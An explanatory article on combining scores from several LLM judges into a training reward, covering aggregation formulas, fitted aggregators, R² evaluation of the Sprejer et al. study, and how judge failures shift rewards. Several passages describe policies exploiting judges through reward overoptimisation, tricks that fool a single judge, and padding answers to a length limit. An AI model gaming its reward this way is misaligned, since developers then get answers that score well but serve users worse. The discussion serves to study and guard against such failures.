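# Rewards from Several LLM Judges: Faulty Judges and Corrupted Preference Data

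## What is a reward built from several LLM judges?

A reward built from several LLM judges is a single number that merges the grades several large language models (LLMs) give to an answer. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it to give good answers by scoring each answer with a reward and adjusting the model to raise that score. A program can compute the reward for arithmetic or code by checking the result, but no program can do this for medical advice or a cover letter. Developers have therefore turned to other language models as graders, and some use several at once.

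### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The method grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF starts with a model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers, then adds three steps.

First, a human rater sees two answers to the same prompt and either picks the better one or rates each one. Each choice or rating is a preference label.

Developers then fit a reward model to the labels. This is a function r that takes a prompt x and an answer a and returns a number. The usual recipe, which the Meta researchers Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) set out in *The Perfect Blend*, is the Bradley–Terry model. It ties the reward to the chance that a person prefers answer a to answer b:

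P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of two points raises that chance to about 88%. Fitting means choosing the parameters of r that make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, so the absolute level of the reward is meaningless, and an answer that scores 3 on one prompt may be better than an answer that scores 5 on another.

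In the last step the reward model takes the raters' place. The model in training, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. Training maximises

average r(x, a) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the starting model's, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement. A policy that moves far enough can find answers that score well and are bad, a failure known as reward overoptimisation, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, trace to the reward's inability to tell excellent answers from merely great ones. Xu and colleagues make the further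 point that the penalty limits the drift and leaves the faults of the reward model where they were.

### Judges and rubrics

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect. A cheaper option is an LLM judge, a language model whose prompt contains a rubric with written instructions on what to look for and how to score it. The truthfulness judge in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) is typical. Its rubric describes each band of a scale from 0.0 to 4.0. A response with a demonstrably false core claim can score at most 0.9. The rubric excludes tone and usefulness because other judges cover those.

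The truthfulness rubric is the same for every prompt, but much recent work uses "rubric" to mean a checklist for one particular prompt, with weighted items such as "tells the patient to seek emergency care".

The review *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) sorts rewards by source into models fitted to preference data, rule-based checks and LLM judges. A panel is a set of judges whose scores go into one reward. It can belong to two of these groups because the judges supply the scores, but the function that merges them may be fitted to preference labels. Most of the trouble with corrupted labels comes from fitting this function to them.

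### Why developers use more than one judge

Each LLM judge has its own scoring tendencies, and a policy trained on its scores learns them. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Judging the Judges* by training one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, five times with the same medical prompts and rubrics but a different judge each time. They tested the models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The untrained model scored 0.257, and the five trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339. The choice of judge alone therefore changed the score by up to 0.043, about half of the largest gain from training.

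Length was the clearest of these habits. On a subset of 1,000 prompts, 4.2% of the untrained model's answers hit a 4,000-character limit. After training with identical rubrics, the share rose to 97% with gpt-oss-120b as judge and 16.3% with Gemini-2.5-flash-lite. The judges also had different strengths. Training with DeepSeek-V3.1 gave better results on communication and emergency referrals, while training with GPT-4o-mini gave better results on hedging and data tasks.

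In a post on the Alignment Forum, José Faustino, a co-author of the study by Sprejer and colleagues, gives two reasons to use a panel of judges. A policy can learn a trick that fools one judge, but fooling several should be harder. The biases of many independent judges should also cancel out. The second reason depends heavily on the judges being independent. If all the judges are biased toward long answers, their average score is too, and Liu and colleagues concede that their own panel does not address biases that its judges share. The judges on a panel can differ in rubric, underlying model or both, but a panel that uses ten rubrics with a single model is still exposed to that model's errors.

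Apart from bias, another reason to use several judges is that quality has several dimensions, some of which conflict. An answer can be true but useless, for example. Sprejer and colleagues have one judge for conciseness and another for explanatory depth, and few answers will score highly on both. Separate scores keep such conflicts visible until a person or a fitted function resolves them.

### One answer on its way through a panel

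In an invented example, a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe with a certain blood-pressure drug, and the policy writes four answers. Three judges score the first answer from 0 to 4, each using its own rubric. The truthfulness judge gives it 3.6, the helpfulness judge gives it 3.0, and the conciseness judge gives it 0.9 because it is six paragraphs long. The aggregator is the rule that combines these scores into one number. Here it is a plain average, so the reward is 2.5.

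The other three answers earn 2.0, 3.0 and 1.5. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the training algorithm in many of the studies below, compares each answer's reward with those of its group. The four rewards have a mean of 2.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.56, so the first answer gets (2.5 − 2.25) / 0.56, or roughly +0.45. The second gets −0.45, the third +1.34 and the fourth −1.34. The update then makes the first and third answers somewhat more probable and the other two somewhat less so, and training moves on to the next prompt. Liu and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt.

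Unlike a plain average, a fitted aggregator needs preference labels. Developers run all the judges on a set of labeled answers and choose the function whose output comes closest to the labels. If the raters who provided the labels cared a great deal about truth and hardly at all about brevity, the function will give much more weight to the scores for truth. Sprejer and colleagues studied aggregators of this kind, using ten judges and labels from simulated people, but did not train a policy.

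Faults can enter at two places. One is the judges' scores, which are the aggregator's inputs. Suppose the developer replaces the model behind the conciseness judge, and the judge's score for the six-paragraph answer rises from 0.9 to 2.1. The reward then rises from 2.5 to 2.9, although the answer is the same.

The other place errors can enter is the labels, which define the target. Suppose the raters mistook length for care and gave long answers higher scores. Even if all three judges work perfectly, the fitted aggregator will learn that a low conciseness score predicts a high label, and it will reward the policy for padding.

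A faulty judge is easier to notice than faulty labels. Fitting compares the judges' scores with the labels, so it can expose a judge whose scores have stopped making sense, but it has nothing to check the labels against. In his post, Faustino leaves open whether the function would cope with a judge that has a bad rubric and whether one person's bad preferences could poison it. Plain averaging avoids the second problem because it doesn't use the labels, but for the same reason it can't learn what the raters wanted.

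### Where such rewards have trained models

Rewards with many criteria are now common in published training work. They are easy to confuse with rewards from many judges, which are much rarer.

The early landmark, *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), used a single judge. It collected about 256,000 answers from a pool of 17 models and had GPT-4 score each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It averaged the four scores and fitted a reward model to these averages and some human preference data. It then used the reward model to pick the best of several answers and to train a chat model by reinforcement learning. Scoring the four qualities separately seems to have helped a little. On four datasets of human preferences, the reward model picked the preferred answer 71.0% of the time, against 69.9% for a version fitted to one overall GPT-4 score.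 The comparison isn't clean, because GPT-4 saw four answers side by side when it gave the separate scores but one at a time when it gave the overall score. GPT-4's scores serve directly as labels, so any fault in its judging becomes part of the training target.

Meta's "mixture of judges", described by Xu and colleagues, put several judges inside the training loop but used them as vetoes instead of averaging their scores. Some judges were scripts that checked a mathematical result or ran code. Others were LLMs that looked for factual errors, unsafe content or needless refusals. Each returned pass or fail, and each task had its own selection of judges. A conventional reward model supplied the score, and in one of the three training algorithms they tried, an answer that failed any check had its reward set to zero. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the policy, the method beat PPO,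 the standard RLHF algorithm, by 7.4% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval-2 and 12.5% on Arena-Hard. These gains can't be credited to the judges alone, because the method also used separate reward models and settings for each task. The coding benchmarks give better evidence of the judges' effect. On those, PPO got markedly worse after a certain number of steps, while the new method kept improving.

Checklists became the main type of rubric from 2025. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had an LLM write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and used one judge, gpt-4o-mini, to apply them to the answers of a 7-billion-parameter policy. They tried two ways of turning the criteria into a single number. In one, the judge checked each criterion separately and a fixed formula weighted the results. In the other, the judge read the entire checklist and gave one mark from 1 to 10. The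 single mark worked better overall, so in their best system the aggregation happened inside the judge, where it could not be seen. Compared with a judge giving marks without a rubric, the relative gain was up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. The HealthBench figure deserves some caution because gpt-4o-mini was also the grader there, while the GPQA Diamond figure does not depend on a judge's taste in the same way.

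Reports on trained models follow this pattern. Moonshot AI's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a large production model trained with a reward that combined automatic checks with a "self-critique rubric reward", in which the model evaluates its own outputs. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a commentary on that report, adds that the model compares answers in pairs against internal rubrics. This setup uses one judge with several criteria, and the judge is closely related to the policy. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which trained a model to write research reports using search tools, a judge scores each rubric item 0, 0.5 or 1, and the items are weighted. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a similar reward for the same kind of task and adds smaller rewards for format, citations and use of search.

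Later experiments still use a single judge. *Rubricon* (2026) compares two sources of rubrics by training Qwen3.5-9B on each, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scores both the training answers and the final test. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) uses gpt-oss-120b to decide whether an answer meets each criterion, and warns that training can amplify even small systematic biases in scoring. Liu and colleagues used the same judge, with different rubrics and a different policy, in the experiment where 97% of answers were filled to the limit.

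Liu and colleagues come closest to using a full panel, because they combine the scores of two judges from different companies into one reward. Training on the unweighted average of Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a HealthBench score of 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 from training with each judge alone. Their best version paired DeepSeek-V3.1 with GPT-4o-mini, gave more weight to the more certain score, and left answers on which the judges strongly disagreed out of training. It reached 0.364, against 0.339 for the best single judge. GPT-4o-mini was again used for both training and evaluation, but the panel still came first when a model from another family regraded the answers. On GPQA Diamond, the panel led by only 0.412 to 0.406, a difference that could be due to chance.

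To their knowledge, earlier work had used judge ensembles only for evaluation. Meta's vetoes are a partial exception, but the claim holds fairly well for work that merges judges' scores. *JudgeBlender* (2024) combines several prompts or models to assess relevance, but doesn't use the result for training. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) does train a policy with its judge, but it reports a majority vote of five judges only in its evaluation of the reward model. Liu and colleagues cite another case from 2026, in which a policy was trained against one judge while a separate panel of three checked for cheating.

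Cost is probably part of the explanation. In *Autorubric* (2026), calls to one judge cost about $12 for a small run of 50 training steps. Ten judges at the same price would cost about $120, and serious training runs are far longer. *JudgePanel* (2026) tries to avoid this cost by training a single compact judge to carry out the panel's deliberation.

### Measuring agreement with the labels: R²

Without a trained policy to test, researchers have to evaluate an aggregator by how well its merged score predicts the preference labels. Sprejer and colleagues measure this with R², the share of the variance in the labels that the predictions explain. For example, suppose five answers have labels of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, with an average of 6.

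| Answer | Label | Prediction | Squared error | Squared distance of label from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 8 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 10 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| Sum | | | 17 | 40 |

R² is 1 minus the ratio of the two sums, or 1 − 17/40 = 0.575. Perfect predictions would give 1, predicting 6 every time would give 0, and predictions worse than that would give a negative number. The example's numbers were chosen to match one of the study's two fitted aggregators, which had an R² of 0.575. The other had 0.578. An R² of this size leaves room for sizeable mistakes. In the example, most predictions are off by two points, and B gets a higher predicted score than C although the rater preferred C.

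Now take a second aggregator that scores every answer exactly two points too low, giving 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Its squared errors add up to 20, so its R² is 0.5, which is worse than the first aggregator's. But it puts all five answers in the right order with the right gaps between them. If these were five answers to one prompt, GRPO would subtract the group average, which would remove the constant error and give the policy the same update as the labels themselves. The second aggregator would therefore be better to train on, despite its lower R².

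## How are the judges' scores combined, and how well does the result predict preferences?

Each of K judges scores an answer, and the aggregator combines the scores, s₁ to s_K, into one reward. Some aggregators are fixed formulas, and others have parameters that the developer has to fit to preference labels.

### Fixed formulas

Four formulas cover most of the simple cases:

mean = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

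median = the middle score when the scores stand in order (for even K, halfway between the two middle scores)

minimum = the lowest of s₁, …, s_K

weighted sum = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

The developer can set the weights w by judgement or fit them to labels. If every weight is 1/K, the weighted sum is the mean of the judges' scores.

The earlier ibuprofen example can show how much the choice matters if we add two judges, one for clarity and one for harmlessness. We compare the six-paragraph answer with the third answer, which is short and leaves out a few cautions. The weights are those of a developer who cares most about truth.

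| | Truthfulness | Helpfulness | Conciseness | Clarity | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Long answer | 3.6 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Short answer | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 |

The four formulas then give these rewards:

| Formula | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.70 | 2.88 |
| Median | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 2.4 |
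| Weighted sum | 3.135 | 2.745 |

The mean and the minimum rank the short answer higher, while the median and the weighted sum rank the long one higher. The judges' scores are the same in every row, so the choice of formula would determine whether a policy is pushed toward brevity or thoroughness.

With a mean, good scores on some rubrics make up for bad scores on others. On a panel of ten judges, a single judge can move the mean by at most 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The truthfulness rubric from the first section caps an answer with a false core claim at 0.9, but if the other nine judges each give that answer 3.8, its mean is still 3.51. Its median is 3.8, the same as it would be without the truthfulness judge. The median makes more sense when all the judges share one rubric, because an outlying score is then probably a mistake. When the rubrics differ, the outlying score may come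 from the only judge whose rubric covers the problem.

Taking the minimum of the judges' scores makes every rubric a requirement. This suits truthfulness or safety, where a bad score should lead to a low reward even if the answer is otherwise good. It works much less well for a panel with one judge for conciseness and another for explanatory depth, because the reward would mostly depend on whichever of those two scores was lower.

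The maximum has the opposite problem. Faustino argues against it because one judge that wrongly gives high scores to unsafe answers would then set the reward alone, and he expects the mean to hold up better. (The geometric median, an extension of the median to several dimensions, is another candidate when judges may be faulty.)

### Fitted functions

To fit an aggregator f to a set of labeled answers, the developer chooses the numbers inside it that minimise

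average over the answers of (f(s₁, …, s_K) − label)²

The simplest choice for f is a weighted sum of the judges' scores plus a constant. Raising a given judge's score by one point then changes the result by the same amount whether the score goes from 0 to 1 or from 3 to 4.

A generalized additive model (GAM) drops that restriction. It gives each judge a curve of its own and adds up the results:

f(s₁, …, s_K) = g₁(s₁) + g₂(s₂) + … + g_K(s_K)

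The curve for truthfulness might climb steeply up to 3 and then flatten, so that correcting a false answer would raise the combined score more than refining a true one. The curve for conciseness might rise and then fall if raters dislike answers that are too short. Sprejer and colleagues built each curve as a spline, a smooth line made of simple pieces, with 5 to 10 building blocks per judge. A setting called λ controls the penalty for sharp bends, and they tried values from 0.1 to 100. The method's main attraction is that a developer can plot the fitted curves to see what each judge contributes. The study also used the curves to rank the judges.

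The GAM still has one rigid feature. Raising the helpfulness score from 2 to 3 adds the same amount to the reward whether the answer is true or false. A small neural network can make the value of one score depend on another. The study's network has a single hidden layer:

f(s) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁s + b₁) + b₂, where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Here s is the full list of scores, and fitting sets the entries of W₁, b₁, W₂ and b₂. Each hidden unit computes its own weighted sum of the scores and replaces a negative result with zero. Suppose one unit computes max(0, truthfulness + helpfulness − 5). If an answer scores 3.6 for truthfulness and 3.0 for helpfulness, the unit outputs 1.6, and another half point of helpfulness raises the output to 2.1. If the truthfulness score is 0.9 instead, the sum is negative and the output is zero, with or without the extra half point.

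More flexible functions need more data because they have more parameters to fit. For ten judges, a weighted sum with a constant has 11 parameters, and the GAM has roughly 50 to 100. The network had between 32 and 128 hidden units, giving it 385 to 1,537 parameters. Sprejer and colleagues had about 1,600 answers, so they stopped training the network early, once it had gone 15 passes through the data without improving.

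### Ten rubrics and fourteen personas

The study used 2,000 prompts and their answers from UltraFeedback, the dataset that Cui and colleagues built with GPT-4 as judge. Ten judges scored each answer from 0 to 4, to one decimal place. Each judge had a rubric for one quality: truthfulness, harmlessness, helpfulness, honesty, explanatory depth, instruction-following, clarity, conciseness, logical consistency or creativity. The rubrics are meant to keep these qualities separate. For instance, the helpfulness judge must ignore factual accuracy, and the honesty judge checks for false claims of actions such as browsing the web but leaves factual errors to the truthfulness judge.

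The preference labels came from simulated people. Sprejer and colleagues wrote fourteen personas: a professor, a CEO, a parent, a student, a data scientist, a therapist, a child aged 8 to 12, an ethicist, a privacy advocate, a skeptic, an engineer, a novelist, a non-native speaker and a lawyer. Each has a name and about a line on what that person values. For example, the CEO wants brevity and clear action items, and the novelist enjoys vivid description. A language model read the persona, the task and the answer, then rated how much it liked the answer, using a whole number from 0 to 10. The researchers gave the model no rubric and told it to use its own taste.

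For the main results, each answer got its label from one randomly chosen persona. An appendix instead describes the labels as averages over the personas. The main text must be right about these results, because it compares them with results for averaged labels and finds a large difference.

The aggregators were fitted on 80% of the answers and tested on the other 20%, about 400. An automated search looked for good settings for the GAM and the network. The paper describes only this two-way split, and if the search used the test answers, the reported scores will be slightly too high.

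The paper names Llama-3.1-405B as an example of a model that played the personas, and Faustino confirms that it did so in an earlier version of the study. Neither he nor the paper names the model or models behind the ten judges, though his post refers readers to the appendix of the project's original hackathon submission for that information. The identity of the judges' model matters because a judge and a persona that run on the same model will make some of the same mistakes. If the model treats a false claim as true, the truthfulness judge will give an answer containing that claim a high score, the persona will probably like the answer, and the aggregator's prediction will count as accurate.

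### Results on clean labels

These are the scores on the test answers:

| Aggregator | What the labels determine | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Best single judge, rescaled | Which judge is best | 0.353 |
| Mean of ten judges, rescaled | Nothing | 0.498 |
| Straight-line fits | A slope and a constant | 0.544 |
| GAM | Ten curves | 0.575 |
| Neural network | All the network's weights | 0.578 |

"Rescaled" means that the 0-to-4 scale is stretched to match the personas' 0-to-10 scale, so that 3.0 becomes 7.5. For the straight-line fits, Sprejer and colleagues took the mean score or the best judge's score and let the labels choose the stretch and the starting point:

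prediction = a + b · score

The reported gain from learning, about 15% over the best fixed formula, is relative. In absolute terms, the network explains 8 percentage points more of the variance than the rescaled mean does. Its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about 8% smaller.

More than half of this gain comes from the straight-line fit, which adds 0.046 over the rescaled mean. The network adds another 0.034. A straight line with a positive slope changes the level and spread of the rewards but keeps the answers in the same order, with their gaps in the same proportions. GRPO's scaling within each group cancels both changes, so the policy would get the same updates with the fitted line as with the plain mean. Only the network's additional 0.034 could make a difference to a policy trained with GRPO.

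That remainder could come from unequal weights, curves or interactions between judges. Interactions seem to add very little, since only the network can represent them and its score differs from the GAM's by just 0.003. Strong curvature also looks unlikely, because the search over settings favoured GAMs with fewer building blocks and heavier smoothing. A weighted sum with one fitted weight per judge might therefore have done nearly as well as the network or the GAM. The baselines don't include one, although it would be the easiest fitted aggregator to inspect.

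The summary of results gives 0.544 for the straight-line fits as a group. If that figure holds for both the fit on the best single judge and the fit on the mean, then one judge on a corrected scale predicts the labels as well as the average of ten, and the gap between 0.353 and 0.498 comes mostly from scale.

The study reports no error bars and describes them in its NeurIPS checklist as not relevant to the experiments. By a standard approximation, an R² near 0.58 measured on 400 answers has a standard error of about 0.03. Differences between aggregators are somewhat more certain, because all of them were tested on the same answers and probably predicted many of the same ones poorly. The gain of 0.08 over the rescaled mean is probably real. The gain of 0.034 over a straight line is less certain, and the network's lead over the GAM is too small to show that the network is better.

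An earlier version of the project suggests that such gains depend on the set-up. Faustino and three teammates built it during a 48-hour hackathon, using 10,000 answers, eight personas and a somewhat different set of rubrics. The network's R² was 0.57 and the GAM's 0.56, almost the same as in the later paper, but the plain mean reached only 0.24. Learning therefore improved R² over averaging by 0.33 in the hackathon version and 0.08 in the later paper, and nearly all of the difference came from the mean's lower score in the hackathon. The network's average error there was 1.35 points on the 10-point scale, against 1.83 for the mean.

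Besides its insensitivity to constant errors, described in the first section, R² has another weakness as a guide to training. The study computed it over answers to many different prompts. Almost any model answers easy prompts well, so an aggregator can get a positive R² just by giving higher scores to answers on those prompts. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so an aggregator that did only this would be useless for it. How much of the 0.578 comes from differences between prompts is unknown. Sprejer and colleagues acknowledge that they report no measure of ranking or of usefulness for decisions. They also trained no policy, so it is still an assumption that a higher R² would lead to better answers.

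### Changing the target

An R² of 0.575 leaves more than 40% of the variance unexplained. To find out why, Sprejer and colleagues kept the judges and changed the labels. Using the average of all fourteen personas' scores as the label raised R² to 0.695 for the GAM and 0.690 for the network. With UltraFeedback's original GPT-4 scores as labels, R² was 0.625. When they fitted a separate aggregator to each persona, R² ranged from 0.442 for the child to 0.693 for the student.

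The reason why averaging helps so much is that the aggregator never learns which persona gave the label. One can split each label into two parts:

label = average score of all fourteen personas for this answer + this persona's deviation from that average

The persona is picked at random, so the judges' scores can't predict the deviation. The deviation is still part of the total variance used to compute R², so it limits the R² that any aggregator can reach. Averaging the fourteen scores removes the deviation from the target and also reduces some of the arbitrariness in each score, such as the rounding to a whole number.

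In an invented example, three personas score one answer 9, 7 and 5 and another 6, 4 and 2, and an aggregator exactly predicts the averages, 7 and 4. Its R² is 1 when measured against the averages but about 0.46 when measured against the six separate scores. In the second case, the squared errors add up to 16 and the squared deviations from the overall average of 5.5 add up to 29.5, so R² is 1 − 16/29.5.

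Much of the rise from 0.575 to 0.695 therefore comes from changing the labels used to test the aggregator. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average label among answers with the same judge scores, and that average is the same whether each label comes from one random persona or is averaged over all fourteen. With unlimited data, both kinds of label would produce the same aggregator and the same reward. With 1,600 answers, the averaged labels should give a somewhat better fit because they contain less noise, but the study doesn't separate this improvement from the effect of changing the test.

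The two figures also allow a rough check on the study's explanation that the diversity of preferences limits performance more than the quality of the aggregation does. If the GAM predicts the personas' averages equally well whichever labels it was fitted to, the ratio 0.575/0.695 implies that the averages account for about 83% of the variance in the mixed labels and disagreement between personas for the other 17%. If the noisier labels made the fit worse, disagreement accounts for even less. So of the 42.5% of variance that the GAM left unexplained, at most about 17 points came from disagreement. The larger remaining part could come from the aggregator or equally from the judges, whose ten scores may leave out things that the personas cared about.

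The child persona's low R² may come from inconsistent ratings, since Sprejer and colleagues suspect that some personas rate less consistently than others. The child may also want answers to be fun and relatable, which no rubric quite measures, although those of the clarity and creativity judges come close. A persona that gives nearly every answer the same score would also have a low R², because there would be little variance to explain. Having each persona rate the same answers twice would show how much of the difference between personas comes from inconsistency.

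The correlations in one of the paper's appendices are hard to reconcile with its main results. In the appendix's plots of the mean judge score against the labels, the correlation is 0.89 for the GPT-4 labels and 0.62 for the mixed personas. The square of a correlation is the R² of the best straight line, so the mean alone should reach an R² of about 0.79 and 0.38. In the main results, R² is 0.625 for the GPT-4 labels with all ten judges available, which is too low to match, and 0.544 for the straight-line fits on mixed personas, which is too high. The plots may use different samples from the main experiment, but the mismatch is a reason not to rely on the second decimal of any of these numbers.

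### Simulated raters and human ones

Every label in the study came from a language model. The results therefore measure how well one set of LLM scores predicts another, and Sprejer and colleagues list this circularity first among their limitations. They did not check the personas against any human ratings. They also chose the fourteen personas themselves and weighted them equally, and all the prompts are in English. An undated travel grant request on Manifund, *interpretable multi llm judge system for alignment evaluation*, appears to come from the same project. It says that validation against human labels is limited and lists a benchmark on human-annotated data among its plans.

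Simulated evaluators can be checked against real people. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) simulates individual evaluators by showing a model examples of their past judgments, then compares each simulated choice (one answer, the other, or neutral) with the same person's choice on the same item. Its baselines include a judge that knows nothing about the person and a rule that always picks the most common choice. A simulation that can't beat these baselines has captured nothing specific to the individual, however plausible its persona sounds. The fourteen personas have not been tested this way, and a one-line description gives a model much less information than a record of someone's choices.

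Panels have a more modest record so far at predicting human preference labels. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asked eight LLM judges to predict which of two answers people preferred, or whether they tied, in a benchmark about advertising in chatbot responses. It combined the predictions by majority vote, which serves the same role as the mean when judges return choices instead of scores. The vote scored 47.87 where the advertising was labeled and 50.43 where it was not, while the best single judge scored 48.14 and 50.32. The vote therefore did about as well as the best judge in each condition. This is still somewhat useful, because the best judge was Gemini-3.1-Pro in one condition and GPT-5.4 in the other, and a developer without human preference labels could not have known which to pick.

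A judge trained on human preferences beat the vote in both conditions, scoring 50.54 and 55.76, although it was built on a small model, Qwen3-8B. This supports fitting to labels in general, but it isn't direct evidence for fitted aggregators, because this judge read the answers, whereas an aggregator receives only a handful of scores.

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three human experts compared pairs of outputs for 100 samples, and three LLM judges did the same. The judges' majority vote matched the experts' majority 69.2% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches, was about 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

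kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement and kappa figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 56%. The margins of error are wide (plus or minus 9.4 points for agreement and 0.2 for kappa), and one of the three judges, Claude-4-Sonnet, agreed with the experts only half the time. All three judges were also stricter than the experts when deciding whether an output met a rubric item, and taking a vote or a mean passes this shared fault on to the reward.

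A fitted aggregator can correct a shared bias of this kind if the labels it is fitted to are free of that bias. *From Many Voices to One*, from the same NeurIPS workshop as the study by Sprejer and colleagues, instead models the bias explicitly. It treats the true quality of an answer as a hidden variable that influences all the judges' scores, and adds other hidden variables for distractors that also affect several judges at once, which might include length. Agreement between judges is then not automatically evidence of quality, because a distractor may have caused it.

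## What happens when a judge's scores shift or a judge fails?

A judge perturbation is a change in a judge's scores that is not explained by a change in the quality of the answers. The judge may give lower scores to every answer, bunch its scores in the middle of the scale, or return nothing usable. How much the perturbation changes the reward depends on the aggregator and, if the aggregator is fitted, on whether the developer refits it afterwards.

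### Causes of perturbation

The layout and wording of an answer can affect its score even if the content stays the same. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, tested this with altered copies of answers. Some copies differed only in blank lines, spaces or indentation. Others were paraphrases, or longer and shorter versions with the same facts. Four judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick) scored the copies, and the researchers counted how often each score matched the expected one. They also submitted unaltered answers repeatedly. These are the averages over the four judges for a set of student essays and for HarmBench and FORTRESS, two benchmarks about harmful answers:

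| Change to the answer | Essays, scored 1 to 6 | HarmBench, mostly yes or no | FORTRESS, mostly yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (repeated runs) | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Layout only (three versions) | 35.0–52.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes disturb judges more than wording changes do, except on FORTRESS. The top row makes this doubtful for the essays, because the judges' scores matched only 37.5% of the time when nothing had changed, so 35% to 52.5% with a new layout is no sign of damage. On HarmBench, scores did match less often under all three layouts than in the repeated runs. Most tests used only ten answers, which gives a single judge's result a standard error of about 15 points, and the researchers call their findings preliminary. The essay scores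 were unreliable even without a perturbation, which matters for panels because their judges also use scales with many levels.

A judge's leniency can depend on how many rules it has to apply. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues at Princeton compared judges that checked one rule at a time with the same judges checking a whole ruleset. In one of their cases, an AI response tells a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggests trying it for a few weeks, without mentioning a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it was given only the rule on regulated advice from the OpenAI Model Spec, a long document of rules for model behaviour. When it was given the full document, it found none. When the two methods disagreed, checking the whole ruleset nearly always gave the more lenient verdict, and the inconsistency grew with the size of the ruleset in every model tested. Prompting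 the judge to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help, but training the judge and clarifying the rules did. A developer who merges ten rubrics into one prompt to save money may therefore get a judge that misses faults that separate judges would catch.

Replacing the model behind a judge can also shift its scores. In *ROPOLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) gave 16 models the same rubric and compared their scores on 1,000 UltraFeedback answers with the GPT-4 scores in that dataset. On truthfulness, scored from 1 to 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.80 points below GPT-4 and Gemma 4B averaged 0.52 above. Swapping one for the other would move the judge's average by 1.3 points. The Claude models still ranked the answers well, which means much of their error was in the level of the scores.

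In the crudest case, a judge refuses, leaves out a field or breaks the required format, and the developer's program can't read its output. The program then needs a substitute score, and Acharya and colleagues used zero. Across 13 open-weight judges, they found an average failure rate of 0.59% on HelpSteer 2, a set of answers that people rated from 0 to 4 on five qualities, and 3.38% on HelpSteer 3, a multilingual set of answer pairs. Adding three Claude models raised the HelpSteer 3 average to 6.0%, and the worst judge failed 33% of the time.

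The paper attributes that 33% to Gemma 4B, the smallest model. This looks like a mistake, because the paper's chart of the 13 open-weight judges includes Gemma 4B but shows no rate above 16%, and the charted rates average exactly 3.38%. The 33% seems to belong to one of the Claude models. If so, a developer can't avoid unreadable output just by choosing a more capable judge.

The harm from substituting a zero for a failed judge's score depends on the scale. On HelpSteer 2, zero is the worst possible score. HelpSteer 3 uses a scale from −4 to 4 for how much better one answer is than the other, so zero means no preference. Judges failed more often on HelpSteer 3, where the substitution does less damage.

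Even low failure rates add up across a panel. If ten judges each fail independently 0.59% of the time, about 6% of answers get at least one false zero. If each fails 3.38% of the time, about 29% do.

### One false zero on a panel of ten

Suppose ten judges score an answer from 0 to 4 and give it 2.4, 2.6, 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2, 3.4 and 3.6. The mean and the median are both 3.0. If one of the judges that gave 3.0 instead returns unreadable output and the program records a zero, the mean falls to 2.7. The median is then halfway between 2.9 and 3.0, so it falls only to 2.95.

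The median moves so little here because the middle scores are close together. If instead four judges give 1.0, five give 3.5, and the tenth drops from 3.0 to 0, the median falls from 3.25 to 2.25, while the mean again falls by 0.3. Panels may well produce split scores like these when their rubrics conflict, for example when some judges reward conciseness and others explanatory depth.

A change of 0.3 in reward can have a large effect because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within a group, and answers from one policy to one prompt often have similar rewards. For example, four answers might have mean scores of 3.0, 2.9, 2.8 and 2.7. The best answer gets an advantage of +1.34, and the update makes it more probable. If one of ten judges wrongly scores that answer alone 0 instead of 3, its reward falls to 2.7 and its advantage to −0.90, so the update makes it less probable.

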